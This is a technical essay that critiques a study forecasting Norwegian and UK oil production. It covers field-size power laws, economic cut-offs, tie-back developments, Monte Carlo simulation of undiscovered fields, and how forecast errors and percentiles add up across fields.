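Fiévet and colleagues fitted power laws to the larger fields in each country and found exponents of α = 1.2 ± 0.1 for Norway and 1.4 ± 0.1 for the UK. Both curves flatten at smaller sizes, which they attribute to incomplete sampling. The higher British exponent implies relatively more small fields, but part of the difference may arise because the UK tends to split structures that Norway would count as one field.

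Their printed formula makes N(S) proportional to 1/S^(1+α). That exponent normally belongs to the density, which is the number of fields per unit of size:

n(S) = αC/S^(1+α)

The formula is probably a misprint, because the paper's numbers fit the usual definition much better. Fiévet and colleagues say that extending the power law down to 1 million barrels would give 10 to 100 times as many fields as are known. Norway had 76 known fields, 52 of them above 50 million barrels. Extending the curve down from those 52 with an exponent of 1.2 gives about 5,700 fields, or 75 times the known number. An exponent of 2.2 gives about 284,000, or more than 3,700 times.

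To find how much oil these fields hold, multiply the density by field size and add up over the range. For fields between sizes a and b, the volume is

V = αC/(α − 1) × (a^(1−α) − b^(1−α))

(If α = 1, the volume is C × ln(b/a).) The table applies this to fields between 1 and 5,000 million barrels.

| Exponent α | 1 to 10 million barrels | 10 to 50 million | 50 to 5,000 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 13% | 13% | 74% |
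| 1.0 | 27% | 19% | 54% |
| 1.2 (Norway) | 45% | 21% | 34% |
| 1.4 (UK) | 62% | 20% | 18% |

With Norway's exponent, fields of 1 to 10 million barrels would hold more oil than all fields above 50 million barrels. The smaller fields' share would range from 36% to 54% within the stated error of ±0.1 in α.

The calculation shows that large fields dominate the total when α is well below 1, and that small fields gain share as α rises. Fiévet and colleagues write the opposite, that exponents above 1 mean the largest fields control the total. In the world tally, the exponents are all below 1 and large fields dominate. According to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Global oil, gas fields, sizes tallied, analyzed*, the 39,833 known fields below 100 million barrels hold about 86 billion barrels, or 6% of all the oil discovered. With α = 1.2, fields between 1 and 100 million barrels would hold 74% of the oil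 in the table's size range.

The table extends a line fitted to large fields down to much smaller ones, so I would not read it as an estimate of how much oil Norway has.

The table shows that a forecast depends strongly on the cut-off, since most of the fields still to come are dwarfs. With α = 1.2, a cut-off at 10 million barrels excludes about two-thirds of the oil in fields between 1 and 50 million barrels. Halving the cut-off to 5 million would raise the developable oil in fields below 50 million by 54%, while doubling it to 20 million would lower it by 47%.

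### The case for a cut-off near 10 million barrels

Fiévet and colleagues give an economic reason for leaving out the smallest fields. For a number of small Norwegian fields, they divided estimated revenue by investment and plotted the ratio against each field's estimated ultimate recovery. They inferred that fields below about 10 million barrels are not viable unless the oil price rises well above $100 a barrel. They think two errors probably offset each other, because the record omits many small fields but companies wouldn't develop most of those fields anyway.

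They don't measure either error, and the two seem to offset each other only partly. If the Norwegian power law held down to 10 million barrels, the 52 known giants would imply about 300 fields between 10 and 50 million barrels. The order of discovery gives an estimate of only 88 dwarfs of all sizes. Economics can't explain the gap, because all 300 fields would be above the cut-off. Either the power law fails well above 10 million barrels or the estimate of 88 is far too low.

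Fiévet and colleagues' main example is Gaupe, where companies invested $380 million in a field with about 1.2 million barrels of oil, worth about $120 million at $100 a barrel. They find it unsurprising that investment stopped in 2013.

The Norwegian Offshore Directorate's official record, *GAUPE*, suggests that the field did less badly than the study implies. Gaupe produced 4.8 million barrels of oil equivalent, including 1.5 million barrels of oil and 0.46 billion cubic metres of gas, which made up about 60% of the total. If the gas and other liquids had sold for half the price of oil per barrel equivalent, revenue at $100 oil would have been about $310 million. That is still less than the investment, even before running costs, but more than twice the value in the study. Investment stopped in 2013 because the development was finished, and Gaupe went on producing until 2018.

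When production from Gaupe began in 2012, the operator BG expected about 30 million barrels of oil equivalent, according to Offshore Energy's *BG Starts Production from Gaupe Field, Off Norway*, so no one set out to develop a field that small. The approved plan had a budget of $415 million, according to Upstream's *Norway gives Gaupe nod* (2010), or about $14 per expected barrel. The actual investment was about $80 per barrel produced. The reservoir consisted of poorly connected segments, and the two wells recovered only about 2% of the oil in place.

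Gaupe is therefore good evidence that a field of 5 million barrels could not repay that investment, but weak evidence about what companies do when they know a field is small, because they might choose a cheaper development. The plot of small fields may have the same problem. If a field turns out to be smaller than expected after the company has spent the money, its estimated recovery and revenue both fall, so it appears among the small, unprofitable fields even though the company planned for a larger one.

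A cut-off also depends on costs that vary from place to place. Suppose a field costs $400 million to develop and each barrel brings in $40 after running costs and an allowance for delay. The field needs 10 million barrels to break even. If the same field lies close to a platform with spare capacity and costs $200 million to develop, 5 million barrels are enough.

One alternative is to include the economic filter in the discovery model. *Forecasting rates of hydrocarbon discoveries in a changing economic environment* (1984) did this for the northern and central UK North Sea. It corrected for discoveries that companies had not reported, then estimated the number and sizes of undiscovered fields as of 1983.

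### Connecting small finds to existing platforms

Most small Norwegian discoveries don't justify their own platform. Companies instead develop them as tie-backs, drilling wells on the seabed and connecting them by pipeline to a platform that already serves another field. In *Production, operating Fields and investments*, the Norwegian Offshore Directorate expects most new development plans to be for relatively small tie-backs. It also reports that companies are considering reopening three closed fields in the Ekofisk area as tie-backs, so a field that falls below the minimum size for development can later rise above it.

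The finds in Offshore Norge's survey are mostly small and close to platforms:

| Size, million barrels of oil equivalent | Undeveloped finds | Combined volume, million barrels |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 31 | 43 | 686 |
| 31 to 126 | 37 | 1,837 |
| Over 126 | 3 | 843 |

The 43 smallest finds average about 16 million barrels. Of the 82 finds with a known distance to a platform that can process their output, 75 lie within about 50 kilometres. Offshore Norge believes that companies could develop most of the finds with established technology, and that the main obstacles are cost, access to platforms and slow decisions.

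Offshore Norge's survey excluded finds that the directorate considers unlikely to be profitable even in the long run. It also excluded finds below 6.3 million barrels of oil equivalent because they have little relevance as stand-alone developments. This size limit suggests that the study's cut-off, near 10 million barrels, is about the right order of magnitude for Norway. But the survey counts gas as well as oil, while the study's cut-off counts only oil. A find with 12 million barrels of oil equivalent might contain just 5 million barrels of oil and still be worth developing for its gas.

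Recent tie-back plans are weak evidence of where the cut-off lies, because the finds are often well above it. Equinor's discovery near the Snorre field, for example, may hold 25 to 89 million barrels of oil equivalent, according to Enerdata's *Equinor announces 25-89 mboe oil discovery in the North Sea (Norway)* (2026). The company plans to connect it quickly to existing seabed equipment and produce it through the Snorre A platform. It is also piloting a faster and cheaper way to develop seabed fields, which could lower the cut-off if it works.

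A tie-back can also add value beyond the oil it produces. energy-pedia reports the directorate's view that a new connection spreads the platform's fixed costs over more production and may keep the older field open for longer. A find slightly below the cut-off could therefore still be worth developing. A model that simulates each field independently leaves out this benefit.

### When the platform closes first

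If a platform shuts before a company connects a nearby field to it, the field may need a longer pipeline or its own platform, and it would then have to contain more oil to be profitable. A field of 15 million barrels could therefore be profitable to develop in 2026 but not in 2036, even if the oil price and the geology stayed the same.

Large finds can face the same deadline. Gro, one of the biggest undeveloped gas discoveries on the Norwegian shelf, lies about 160 kilometres from the Åsta Hansteen field. Offshore Engineer's *Norway Flags Major Gas Discovery as Development Window Narrows* (2026) reports the directorate's warning that companies must connect Gro before the Åsta Hansteen facilities close.

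Small finds are especially at risk of being left undeveloped because they don't move through planning any faster than large ones. Offshore Norge cites a 2020 analysis by the consultancy Menon Economics, which found no clear relationship between a discovery's size and the time companies took to develop it. Companies often use the same review procedures for a small tie-back as for a major project, and the small project tends to lose when the two compete for staff. It can be sensible for each company to wait for more information, even if nobody then develops the find in time.

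An ageing platform may be an unattractive host even while it is still operating. Once its own production is low, the connected fields have to pay more of its running costs, and Offshore Norge says only large additional volumes can keep each field's share acceptable. Many older platforms also have little spare capacity for gas. The nearest platform is therefore not always usable, and the short distances in the survey make the finds look easier to develop than they are.

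Norwegian fields have often produced for longer than companies expected, a number of them by 10 to 30 years, according to the directorate. There are no public figures for how long each platform can keep operating, so an outsider can't calculate how many of the 83 finds will go undeveloped because a platform closes first. A forecaster can at least let the size cut-off vary with distance and date, instead of applying 10 million barrels everywhere until 2030.

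### Discoveries are getting smaller

The cut-off matters more as typical discoveries shrink towards it. The IEA estimates that the average conventional discovery worldwide fell from about 150 million barrels of oil equivalent in the 1970s to about 40 million since 2010. Oil has made up about 55% of the volume discovered in the 2020s, so a find of 40 million barrels of oil equivalent would typically contain about 22 million barrels of oil. Some finds are still much larger, such as the 1.5 billion barrels of oil and gas discovered off Guyana in 2015.

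Norwegian discoveries are now smaller than that world average. In 2025, which the Norwegian Offshore Directorate calls one of the best exploration years of the past decade, explorers made 21 discoveries with a preliminary total of 67 million standard cubic metres of oil equivalent, an average of about 20 million barrels per discovery. Some finds are much smaller. A notice beside the directorate's *Best exploration year in several years* (2026) describes a September 2026 gas discovery estimated at 1 to 15 million barrels of oil equivalent, a range that spans the study's cut-off.

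The average size of recent finds reflects both depletion and where companies chose to explore. After the oil price fell in 2014 and 2015, investors pressed companies to cut costs and pay out more cash, and explorers concentrated on safer prospects near existing platforms, where fields tend to be small. The directorate thinks larger discoveries are more likely in places where companies have drilled little, including much of the southern Barents Sea.

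Smaller discoveries can still be profitable. The directorate calculates that Norwegian exploration returned about 4 kroner for each krone spent between 2000 and 2025, and close to 2 kroner over the past ten years. These returns account for the cost of dry wells and of discoveries that companies never developed. Fiévet and colleagues simulate new fields by drawing from the sizes of those already producing, which will overestimate the size of future fields if discoveries keep getting smaller.

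## Simulating when later fields start and how much they produce

To forecast output in a given year, a forecaster needs a starting date and a production profile for each later field as well as a size. Fiévet and colleagues supply all three with a Monte Carlo simulation, which they ran 1,000 times for each country. Each run goes through the same steps:

1. Draw the number of fields. Smith's likelihood gives a probability for every pair of totals, one for dwarfs and one for giants. The computer picks a pair at random, so a pair with a probability of 2% comes up in about 2% of runs. For Norway it might pick 91 dwarfs and 57 giants. Of these, 24 dwarfs and 52 giants are already in the record, which leaves 67 dwarfs and 5 giants.
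2. Date the discoveries. The computer fits a logistic curve to the past discoveries in each class, with the upper limit K fixed at the total just drawn. The slope of the curve at any date is the expected number of discoveries per year, so this step turns the two totals into a schedule.
3. Give each field a size and a production curve. The size is a random draw from a stretched exponential fitted to the sizes of existing fields in the same class. For the curve, the study divides each existing field's output by its total production, so that every profile adds up to one, and then averages the profiles. Multiplying the average profile by the size gives the new field's output in barrels.
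4. Add up the production curves. The result is one possible path for the combined output of all later fields.
5. Start again with a new draw, and average the paths once all the runs are done.

Drawing the total first avoids relying on the dwarf curve, which can't determine K by itself. The total also affects a forecast to 2030 less than the number of fields left to find would suggest. In the earlier example of a region with 24 fields after 20 years, final totals of 60 and 300 leave 36 and 276 fields to find, but the two logistic curves imply 16 and 30 discoveries over the next ten years.

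The average path doesn't actually require a simulation. If dates, sizes and profiles are independent of one another, the expected output of one class at time t is

output(t) = S̄ × ∫ λ(s) g(t − s) ds

Here λ(s) is the expected number of discoveries per year at date s, S̄ is the average field size, and g(a) is the fraction of its oil that a field produces per year at age a. The integral covers all discovery dates up to t. Suppose explorers start finding three fields a year, averaging 20 million barrels each, and a typical field produces 40% of its oil in its first five years. After five years the new fields will be producing 24 million barrels a year, and their output will eventually approach 60 million barrels a year. The simulation is useful for estimating the spread around this average.

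Larger fields tend to decline more slowly, so a field's size and production profile are not independent. A simple average of the profiles weights small and large fields equally, so simulated production comes somewhat too early. The average profile will also be too short if it treats production so far as a field's total, because it then leaves out the later production of fields that are still producing. Fiévet and colleagues don't explain how they completed the records for those fields.

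### Fields too young to decline

Fiévet and colleagues simulate fields that are producing but not yet declining, such as Skarv in Norway, as discoveries, because they consider the final size of these fields unknown. Simulated production from discoveries starts at zero, but these new fields already produce oil. The study therefore moves the start of the simulated production back in time until it matches the new fields' output in the last month of data. For example, if the new fields produce 100,000 barrels a day in that month and the simulated production takes three years to reach that level, it starts three years before the data end. A single simulated curve then represents both the new fields and the undiscovered ones, and the forecast total continues from the latest recorded output.

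This procedure uses only one fact about the new fields, their current combined output. One region might get 100,000 barrels a day from a large field in its first year, on the way to a plateau of 400,000, while another gets the same amount from ten small fields about to decline. Given the same simulated stream, both regions would have the same forecast. A field still awaiting development has no output to match, so Johan Sverdrup did not affect this step in 2014, despite its size. The shift also moves every simulated discovery three years earlier, including fields that nobody has found.

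Companies usually estimate a field's size before deciding to develop it. Fiévet and colleagues used official estimates for irregular fields and could have used them here too. Such estimates can be badly wrong. Gaupe, for example, yielded about a sixth of what its operator expected. But for a very large field, even a rough estimate is much better than a random draw.

*Gulf of Mexico Region Oil and Gas Production Forecast* (Zeringue, Hahn and colleagues, 2022) keeps this information for the US part of the Gulf. It was written at the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM), which regulates offshore development. For each known but undeveloped field, it uses the bureau's own estimate of the recoverable volume, a peak rate derived from the relationship between peak output and volume in older fields, and a starting year taken from company plans and press releases. In the forecast, a field of more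 than 200 million barrels of oil equivalent produces at half its peak rate in the first year and at its peak rate for the next four, then declines by 12% a year. For total output to match the estimated volume, the field has to produce about 8.5% of that volume in each peak year, or roughly 70,000 barrels a day for a field of 300 million barrels.

### Why a curve fitted to the total misses later fields

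Fiévet and colleagues say that extrapolating total production does not capture the discovery of dwarf fields well. A simple model shows how this can happen even though the total already includes the output of small fields found in the past.

Suppose a region produces 100 units a year and every field declines continuously at 12% a year. New fields add 4 units of capacity each year, which then decline at the same rate. Total output q follows

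dq/dt = 4 − 0.12q

so that q = 33.3 + 66.7e^(−0.12t). At year 5 a forecaster draws an exponential through the totals for years 0 and 5, which gives a decline rate of 7.2%.

| Year | Original fields | Later fields | Total | Exponential forecast | New capacity per year implied by the exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 54.9 | 15.0 | 69.9 | 69.9 | 3.4 |
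| 10 | 30.1 | 23.3 | 53.4 | 48.9 | 2.4 |
| 15 | 16.5 | 27.8 | 44.4 | 34.2 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 9.1 | 30.3 | 39.4 | 23.9 | 1.2 |

By year 20 the region produces 65% more than the forecast. Differences in decline rates among existing fields can't be the cause, because every field here declines at 12%.

The exponential partly allows for later fields, since without them the total would have declined at 12% instead of 7.2%. But the total can keep declining at 7.2% only if new capacity stays at 4.8% of output, so new capacity has to shrink as output shrinks. The last column shows it falling to 1.2 units a year, while the region keeps adding 4. A logistic curve allows for even less new capacity, because its decline rate rises after the peak.

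The gap closes if additions shrink along with output. If new capacity starts at 4 units and declines continuously at 8% a year, the total is exactly exponential and the forecast is correct. If additions stop in year 5, output in year 20 is 11.6 units, less than half the forecast. If they continue until just before year 15 and then stop, the forecast for year 20 happens to be right, although it was too low in the years before.

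Additions can't stay constant forever in a finite region. A unit of new capacity that declines at 12% a year yields 8.3 units of production over its life, so 20 years of additions require new fields containing 667 units. That is 80% of the 833 units the original fields have left to produce, which is a lot to expect of a mature region.

Additions appear to be getting harder to sustain. The IEA puts conventional discoveries so far in the 2020s at about 9 billion barrels of oil equivalent a year, roughly 60% below the average for the 2010s. The Norwegian Offshore Directorate thinks Norway can avoid a rapid decline in production only if companies explore more in less-drilled areas. The logistic curves in the Norway and UK study allow for a slowdown in discoveries, but not for their shrinking size.

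### From discovery to first production

The fields that start producing in a given year are mostly old discoveries. The IEA found that companies took about seven years on average to go from discovery to a final investment decision for projects that started before 2010, and nine for later projects. Construction can then take a year or two for a simple project on land or in shallow water, but often takes five years or more in deep water. The total time varies widely. Liza, off Guyana, went from discovery to production in less than five years, while the Gorgon gas field in Australia took about 35.

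The IEA's recent averages are eight years from discovery to approval and six years for construction, so a field discovered in 2014 would start producing in 2028. Most of the new production in a forecast from 2014 to 2030 should therefore come from fields already discovered by 2014. The simulation by Fiévet and colleagues doesn't include this delay. Unless its discovery dates are actually the dates when production started, its simulated oil arrives years too early, except from fields that are developed unusually quickly.

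Forecasters can't simply add the IEA's averages to a discovery date, because those averages give more weight to larger projects and cover only fields that reached production. They need the probability that a new discovery will be producing after five, ten or twenty years, and the chance that it never will.

Start dates can slip even when a forecaster knows which field is coming. BOEM's *2022-2031 Oil and Gas Production Forecast Review* (2024) compares the start dates BOEM expected in 2021 for seven Gulf fields with the actual or updated dates. Four dates stayed in the expected year, and the other three slipped by one, two and four years. The one-year delay at Shell's Vito field accounted for nearly half of the forecast's error for oil in 2022. Since none of the seven fields was early, a simulation that makes early and late starts equally likely would probably be too optimistic.

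### Adding prices and investment decisions

The Norway and UK study accounts for the oil price only through the economic cut-off, but the price also affects how many wells explorers drill, which discoveries companies develop and how quickly they extract the oil. Forecasters had included some of these effects in simulations well before 2014. *Forecasting oil and gas reserves and production in the UK North Sea* (1996), a University of Aberdeen thesis, used Monte Carlo methods to simulate exploration between 1995 and 2014, with both geological and economic risks.

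Jakobsson, Bentley and colleagues (2012), in *The end of cheap oil*, model a producer who chooses each field's production profile to maximise net present value, the sum of future profits with later ones discounted. The reservoir, the technology and economic conditions limit the choice. They combined this field model with random discoveries of fields whose sizes follow a lognormal distribution. Regional production peaked while a substantial fraction of the recoverable oil was still in the ground, as on a Hubbert curve, although they had not assumed one.

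A much simpler model is enough to show why the price affects the profile. Suppose a field can yield R barrels and declines exponentially at the rate D, so its initial output is DR barrels a year. Each barrel earns p dollars after running costs. Capacity to produce one barrel a year costs c dollars, and the company discounts future income at the rate ρ. The net present value is

NPV = R × (pD/(ρ + D) − cD)

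which is highest when

D = √(pρ/c) − ρ

With a discount rate of 10% and a capacity cost of $100, the most profitable decline rate is 4.1% a year if a barrel earns $20, 10% if it earns $40, and 14.5% if it earns $60. At higher prices it pays to install more capacity, so the field starts at a higher rate and declines faster. The average profile of past fields therefore reflects the prices and costs that companies expected when they developed those fields, and later fields may be developed differently.

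Kemp and Stephen (2019), in *Prospects for Activity in the UK Continental Shelf*, concentrated on the decision to develop. They replaced the logistic curve with assumptions about exploration. In their middle scenario, the number of exploration wells falls from 10 in 2019 to 2 in 2050, and about one in four succeeds, which gives 47 discoveries. Development costs are random, and so is the size of each discovery, which comes from a lognormal distribution whose average falls over time. In the central North Sea and Moray Firth, for instance, the average falls from 25 million barrels of oil equivalent in 2020 to 13 million in 2050.

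A project then goes ahead only if its net present value after tax, at a real discount rate of 10%, is at least 30% of the investment. Kemp and Stephen also capped new developments at 12 to 18 a year, depending on the scenario, because the industry can't finance and build everything at once. The table gives their forecasts of UK oil production from 2019 to 2050, in millions of barrels.

| Oil price | Approved fields | Extra investment in existing fields | Known fields without approval | New discoveries | Total |
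|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 3,561 | 229 | 1,820 | 372 | 5,982 |
| $60 | 3,625 | 352 | 3,701 | 693 | 8,370 |
| $70 | 3,658 | 641 | 4,596 | 1,022 | 9,917 |

Production from approved fields hardly changes with the price, because companies have already spent much of the money needed to develop them. Production from known fields that have not been approved is two and a half times as high at $70 as at $50. New discoveries supply 6% to 10% of the total, so the number of undiscovered fields matters much less for the UK than what companies do with the fields they have already found.

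Most of those known fields came from a group of 415 discoveries that Kemp and Stephen call technical reserves. Of these, 98 pass the 30% test at $50 and 238 pass at $70. Fiévet and colleagues estimated that only 46 dwarfs and one giant remained to be added in the whole UK. The counts aren't directly comparable, because Kemp and Stephen included gas fields, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the estimate based on the order of past discoveries missed many potential developments.

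The stricter version of the test, which requires a net present value of 50% of the investment, lowers total oil production by 19% at $50 but by 4% at $70. The effect of price is harder to isolate, because the higher-price scenarios also assume more exploration wells and a higher limit on developments. *Bottom-up modeling of oil production* (Jakobsson, Söderbergh and colleagues, 2014) reviewed nine models and concluded that modellers had largely neglected systematic sensitivity analysis, which could provide more insight. For the UK, such an analysis would mean changing the price while keeping the other assumptions fixed.

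Economic models also have to allow for the delay between a change in price and its effect on production. After the oil price collapsed in late 2014, annual investment in UK field developments fell from about £12 billion in 2015 to between £5 billion and £5.5 billion in 2019, according to figures that Kemp and Stephen cite. Over the same period, UK oil and gas production rose from about 1.43 to 1.74 million barrels of oil equivalent a day, probably in part because projects approved at earlier prices were still starting up. A model that linked each year's output to that year's price would have predicted a fall in production.

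For their Gulf of Mexico forecast, Zeringue and colleagues used a single economic scenario, which assumed that conditions over the next ten years would resemble those of the recent past. They fitted decline curves to more than 3,000 wells, then added known resources that companies had not yet committed to producing and undrilled prospects that the bureau had identified. The table shows the oil forecast in thousands of barrels a day.

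| Year | Existing wells | Known resources not yet committed | Undiscovered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,540 | 350 | 2 | 1,892 |
| 2025 | 1,061 | 842 | 149 | 2,052 |
| 2028 | 756 | 929 | 311 | 1,996 |
| 2031 | 555 | 701 | 594 | 1,850 |

Output from existing wells falls by 64% in nine years, while total output falls by only 2%. Undiscovered fields supply almost a third of the oil in 2031. That looks optimistic because fields take about 14 years on average to go from discovery to production, according to the IEA, although some start much sooner.

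When BOEM checked the first two years of its forecast, the decline curves for existing wells were within 4% of actual oil production in both years, but the total was 9% too high in 2022 and 7% too high in 2023. BOEM attributes the overestimates to the delay at Vito and a shortage of new wells. It had expected activity to return to its pre-2020 level, but companies brought 21% fewer new deepwater wells and 44% fewer new shallow-water wells into production per year from 2021 to 2023 than from 2016 to 2019. Hurricane damage and the pandemic may have contributed. The errors came mostly from the timing and amount of investment, even though new sources made up less than a third of the forecast in those years, a share that rises to 70% by 2031.

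## Adding up the uncertainty

Back-tests give an error margin for each existing field, and the simulation gives one for the fields still to come. A government planning its tax revenue needs the margin for total production, which depends on whether the forecasts for different fields tend to be wrong in the same direction. The errors partly cancel if one field produces less than forecast and another produces more, but not if a fall in the oil price makes companies cut drilling at every field.

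### How field errors combine

Suppose field i supplies the fraction wᵢ of forecast output, and its relative error has a standard deviation of σᵢ. Let ρᵢⱼ be the correlation between the errors of fields i and j, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always move together. The variance of the total's relative error is

σ²(total) = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ wⱼ ρᵢⱼ σᵢ σⱼ

The sum includes each field paired with itself, for which ρ is 1. If N fields all have the same size, the same σ and the same ρ, the N self-pairs contribute σ²/N² each and the other N(N − 1) pairs contribute ρσ²/N² each. Adding them and taking the square root gives

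error of the total = σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

The table shows the result when each field's error is 30%.

| Correlation ρ | 10 fields | 76 fields | 1,000 fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5% | 3.4% | 0.9% |
| 0.05 | 11.4% | 7.5% | 6.8% |
| 0.2 | 15.9% | 13.8% | 13.4% |
| 0.5 | 22.2% | 21.4% | 21.2% |

The study's record includes 76 Norwegian fields. If the fields' errors were independent, the total would be accurate to 3.4%. A correlation of only 0.2 between the fields' errors makes the total's error four times as large, and increasing the number of fields to 1,000 would barely reduce it.

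A correlation of 0.2 arises if each field's error has a shared part with a standard deviation of 13.4% and a separate part with a standard deviation of 26.8%. The shared part is hard to notice in any single field because the separate part is twice as large. But adding fields averages out only the separate parts, so the standard deviation of the total's error can't fall below 13.4%.

Errors also cancel less when fields differ in size. If one field supplies 40% of output and 60 others supply 1% each, independent errors of 30% in each field give a total error of 12.2%, about the same as for six equal fields. If the errors have a correlation of 0.2, the total error is 17.3%.

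Errors can also be negatively correlated, for example if two fields compete for the same drilling rig. But a general effect on all fields can't narrow the range much below the independent case in this way, because the errors of many fields can't all move in opposite directions from one another. For 76 equal fields, the average correlation can't be lower than −1/75. Wrongly assuming independence is therefore much more likely to make a range too narrow than too wide.

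### The independence assumption in the North Sea study

Fiévet and colleagues assumed that errors in different fields were uncorrelated. They supported this with back-tests, in which errors were much smaller for each country's total than for single fields. They compared the fields to a portfolio of assets, with the production forecast as the return and the back-test error as the risk. They considered whether a sharp change in demand could affect many fields at once, but did not observe this at a significant level.

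Smaller errors for the total than for individual fields do not show that the correlation is zero. If the total's error were a quarter of the typical field's, the formula for 76 equal fields would give a correlation of 0.05. Even that small correlation makes the range more than twice as wide as under independence. The paper could have estimated the correlation from its back-tests instead of setting it to zero, although the estimate would have been rough because those tests overlap.

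The formula in the preprint doesn't match the argument:

σ²(country) = (1/N) × (sum of the fields' σ²)

This is the average of the field variances, so if every field has an error of 30%, the country also has an error of 30%, whether N is 5 or 500. But the text says the formula reflects how uncorrelated errors mostly cancel. With equal fields, that would require dividing the sum by N² instead of N. The average also gives a tiny field as much influence as a giant one, whereas the correct formula for independent errors weights each field's variance by the square of its share of output.

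The mistake is probably in the printed formula, not the calculations. The journal version, *A general improved methodology to forecasting future oil production* (Fiévet, Forró and colleagues, 2015), forecasts 5.7 ± 0.3 billion barrels for Norway and 3.0 ± 0.3 billion for the UK by 2030. Norway's margin is about 5%, and it has to cover future discoveries as well as existing fields. Averaging the field variances would give a margin that small only if the typical field's error were below 5%, which seems far too low given the errors at Oseberg.

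(The preprint gives the same forecasts as 188 and 98 million barrels. Multiplying by 30.4, the average number of days in a month, gives the published figures, so the preprint apparently added up monthly values that were in barrels a day.)

### What makes fields miss together

The oil price is the most obvious shared cause, because it affects how much companies spend on wells and maintenance across a whole region. A high price also tends to slow the decline of old fields and make more small discoveries worth developing, so the errors in these two parts of a bottom-up forecast are likely to have the same sign.

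Tax changes can have a similar effect. In *Debiasing probabilistic oil production forecasts*, Nesvold and Bratvold (2022) expected the more favourable terms Norway introduced in 2020 to bring a rush of new projects and redevelopments. Climate policy could have the opposite effect. *The Shadow of Uncertainty* (2025) estimates from Norwegian field data that uncertainty about future policy lowers the value of oil in the ground, especially since the 2015 Paris Agreement, and so weakens the incentive to extract it and explore for more.

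New technology can raise output at many fields within a few years. Fiévet and colleagues themselves attribute the recovery of UK production in the early 1990s to technological innovation. A forecaster in 1990 who extended each field's decline separately would have underestimated output at many fields for the same reason.

The forecaster's method is another source of error shared across fields. If every field's production has a long tail and the forecaster fits an exponential curve to each, nearly all the forecasts will eventually be too low. Back-tests can show this bias only over horizons the production record already covers.

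A simulation can include these causes by drawing one price path, one tax regime and one family of decline curves for all fields in each run, then adding a separate random error to each field. Drawing a new price for every field would let high and low prices cancel within a single run, although in reality all 76 fields face the same oil price.

### Why means add but percentiles don't

The mean of a total always equals the sum of the means, whatever the correlation. The same isn't always true of P10s and P90s, the values with a 10% and a 90% chance that the outcome is lower.

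Petroleum Review (2006) illustrates this with dice. One die has a 1-in-6 chance of showing its lowest number, but two dice have only a 1-in-36 chance of both showing it. Low totals are rarer than low individual results because they require several low results at once.

Suppose 76 fields have a mean of 10 million barrels each, with normally distributed errors of 30%. Each field's P10 is 6.2 million barrels and its P90 is 13.8 million. The range for the total depends on the correlation:

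| Correlation | P10 of the total, million barrels | Mean | P90 of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 726 | 760 | 794 |
| 0.2 | 626 | 760 | 894 |
| 1 | 468 | 760 | 1,052 |

Adding the fields' P10s gives 468 million barrels, which is the total's P10 only if the fields' errors are perfectly correlated. If the correlation is 0.2, the total has about a 1-in-400 chance of being that low, and if the errors are independent, it has almost no chance.

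Companies still add percentiles in their accounts. Under the probabilistic definition, a company's proved reserves are the volume it has a 90% chance of matching or exceeding, which is the P10 in the convention used here and the P90 in many reserves reports. The Society of Petroleum Evaluation Engineers (SPEE, 2021) quotes industry rules that allow statistical aggregation up to the level of a field, property or project and recommend simple addition beyond it. McLane, in *Quantifying Uncertainty Related to Aggregation*, calls this addition mathematically illegitimate and notes that it makes the reported total increasingly conservative. The total may suit investors who want a cautious figure, but it isn't a forecast with a 90% chance of being met. Van Elk, Gupta and Wann (2010), in *Probabilistic Aggregation of Oil and Gas Field Resource Estimates*, warn that simple addition could lead a company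 to defer a worthwhile project, and they consider it essential to estimate the dependence between fields.

Medians don't generally add either. According to Petroleum Review, a reservoir in early production typically has a median two or three times as large as its low estimate (P10 here). If the distribution is lognormal and the ratio is two, the mean is 16% above the median, so adding the medians of many such fields would understate the expected total by about 14%. With a ratio of three, the shortfall would be about 31%.

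The same problem arises when a forecaster adds up years for one field. A bad first year doesn't guarantee a bad second year, so the P10 for two years together is usually higher than the sum of the two annual P10s. The sums match only if the possible outcomes rank in the same order every year. Yet in the Norwegian data that Nesvold and Bratvold examined, the annual figures added up to the cumulative ones for about 80% of the fields that reported both. They suggest companies may have picked one low and one high run of their reservoir model and labelled them P10 and P90. The chance of an outcome falling outside two such scenarios may be far from 20%.

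### Uncertain decline rates raise the expected tail

Field forecasts add up to the mean total only if each one is a mean, and a curve drawn with the average decline rate does not give mean output. Suppose a field's decline rate is equally likely to be 5% or 15% a year. After 20 years of continuous decline, 36.8% of initial output remains at the lower rate and 5.0% at the higher one, so mean output is 20.9% of the initial level. The average rate of 10% leaves only 13.5%, so mean output is 54% higher than a forecast based on that rate.

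| Year | Output at 5% | Output at 15% | Mean of the two | Output at 10% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77.9% | 47.2% | 62.6% | 60.7% | 3% |
| 10 | 60.7% | 22.3% | 41.5% | 36.8% | 13% |
| 20 | 36.8% | 5.0% | 20.9% | 13.5% | 54% |
| 30 | 22.3% | 1.1% | 11.7% | 5.0% | 135% |

The arithmetic is the same as for a region where half the output declines at each rate, except that the two rates are now possibilities for one field. Lowering the decline rate adds more to late output than raising it by the same amount removes. The size of this effect depends strongly on how uncertain the rate is. If the two possible rates are 8% and 12%, mean output after 20 years is only 8% higher than at 10%. The effect is also smaller for cumulative production, most of which comes early. Over the 16 years from 2014 to 2030, mean cumulative production with the 5% and 15% rates would be 7% higher than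 with a 10% rate.

Fiévet and colleagues used only the best-fitting curve for each regular field, so their projections don't average over other curves that fit nearly as well. The correction for past errors may recover some of the missing tail, but only the part that appeared in the back-tests.

In year 20, the field in the example will produce either 76% more or 76% less than the mean output. If 76 equal fields face the same two possibilities independently, their total will typically be within 9% of its mean. But if one shared cause, such as the level of investment, decides the rate for all of them, the total will also be 76% above or below its mean.

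### What operators forecast and what their fields produced

When field forecasts are added up, errors that average zero can cancel, but a persistent bias remains. New fields in Norway provide unusually good evidence of such a bias, because operators must submit a mean, a P10 and a P90 for each year's production when they decide to invest. The authorities don't publish these forecasts, but for *Production Forecasting* (2020), Bratvold, Mohus and colleagues obtained them under a confidentiality agreement and compared them with actual oil production.

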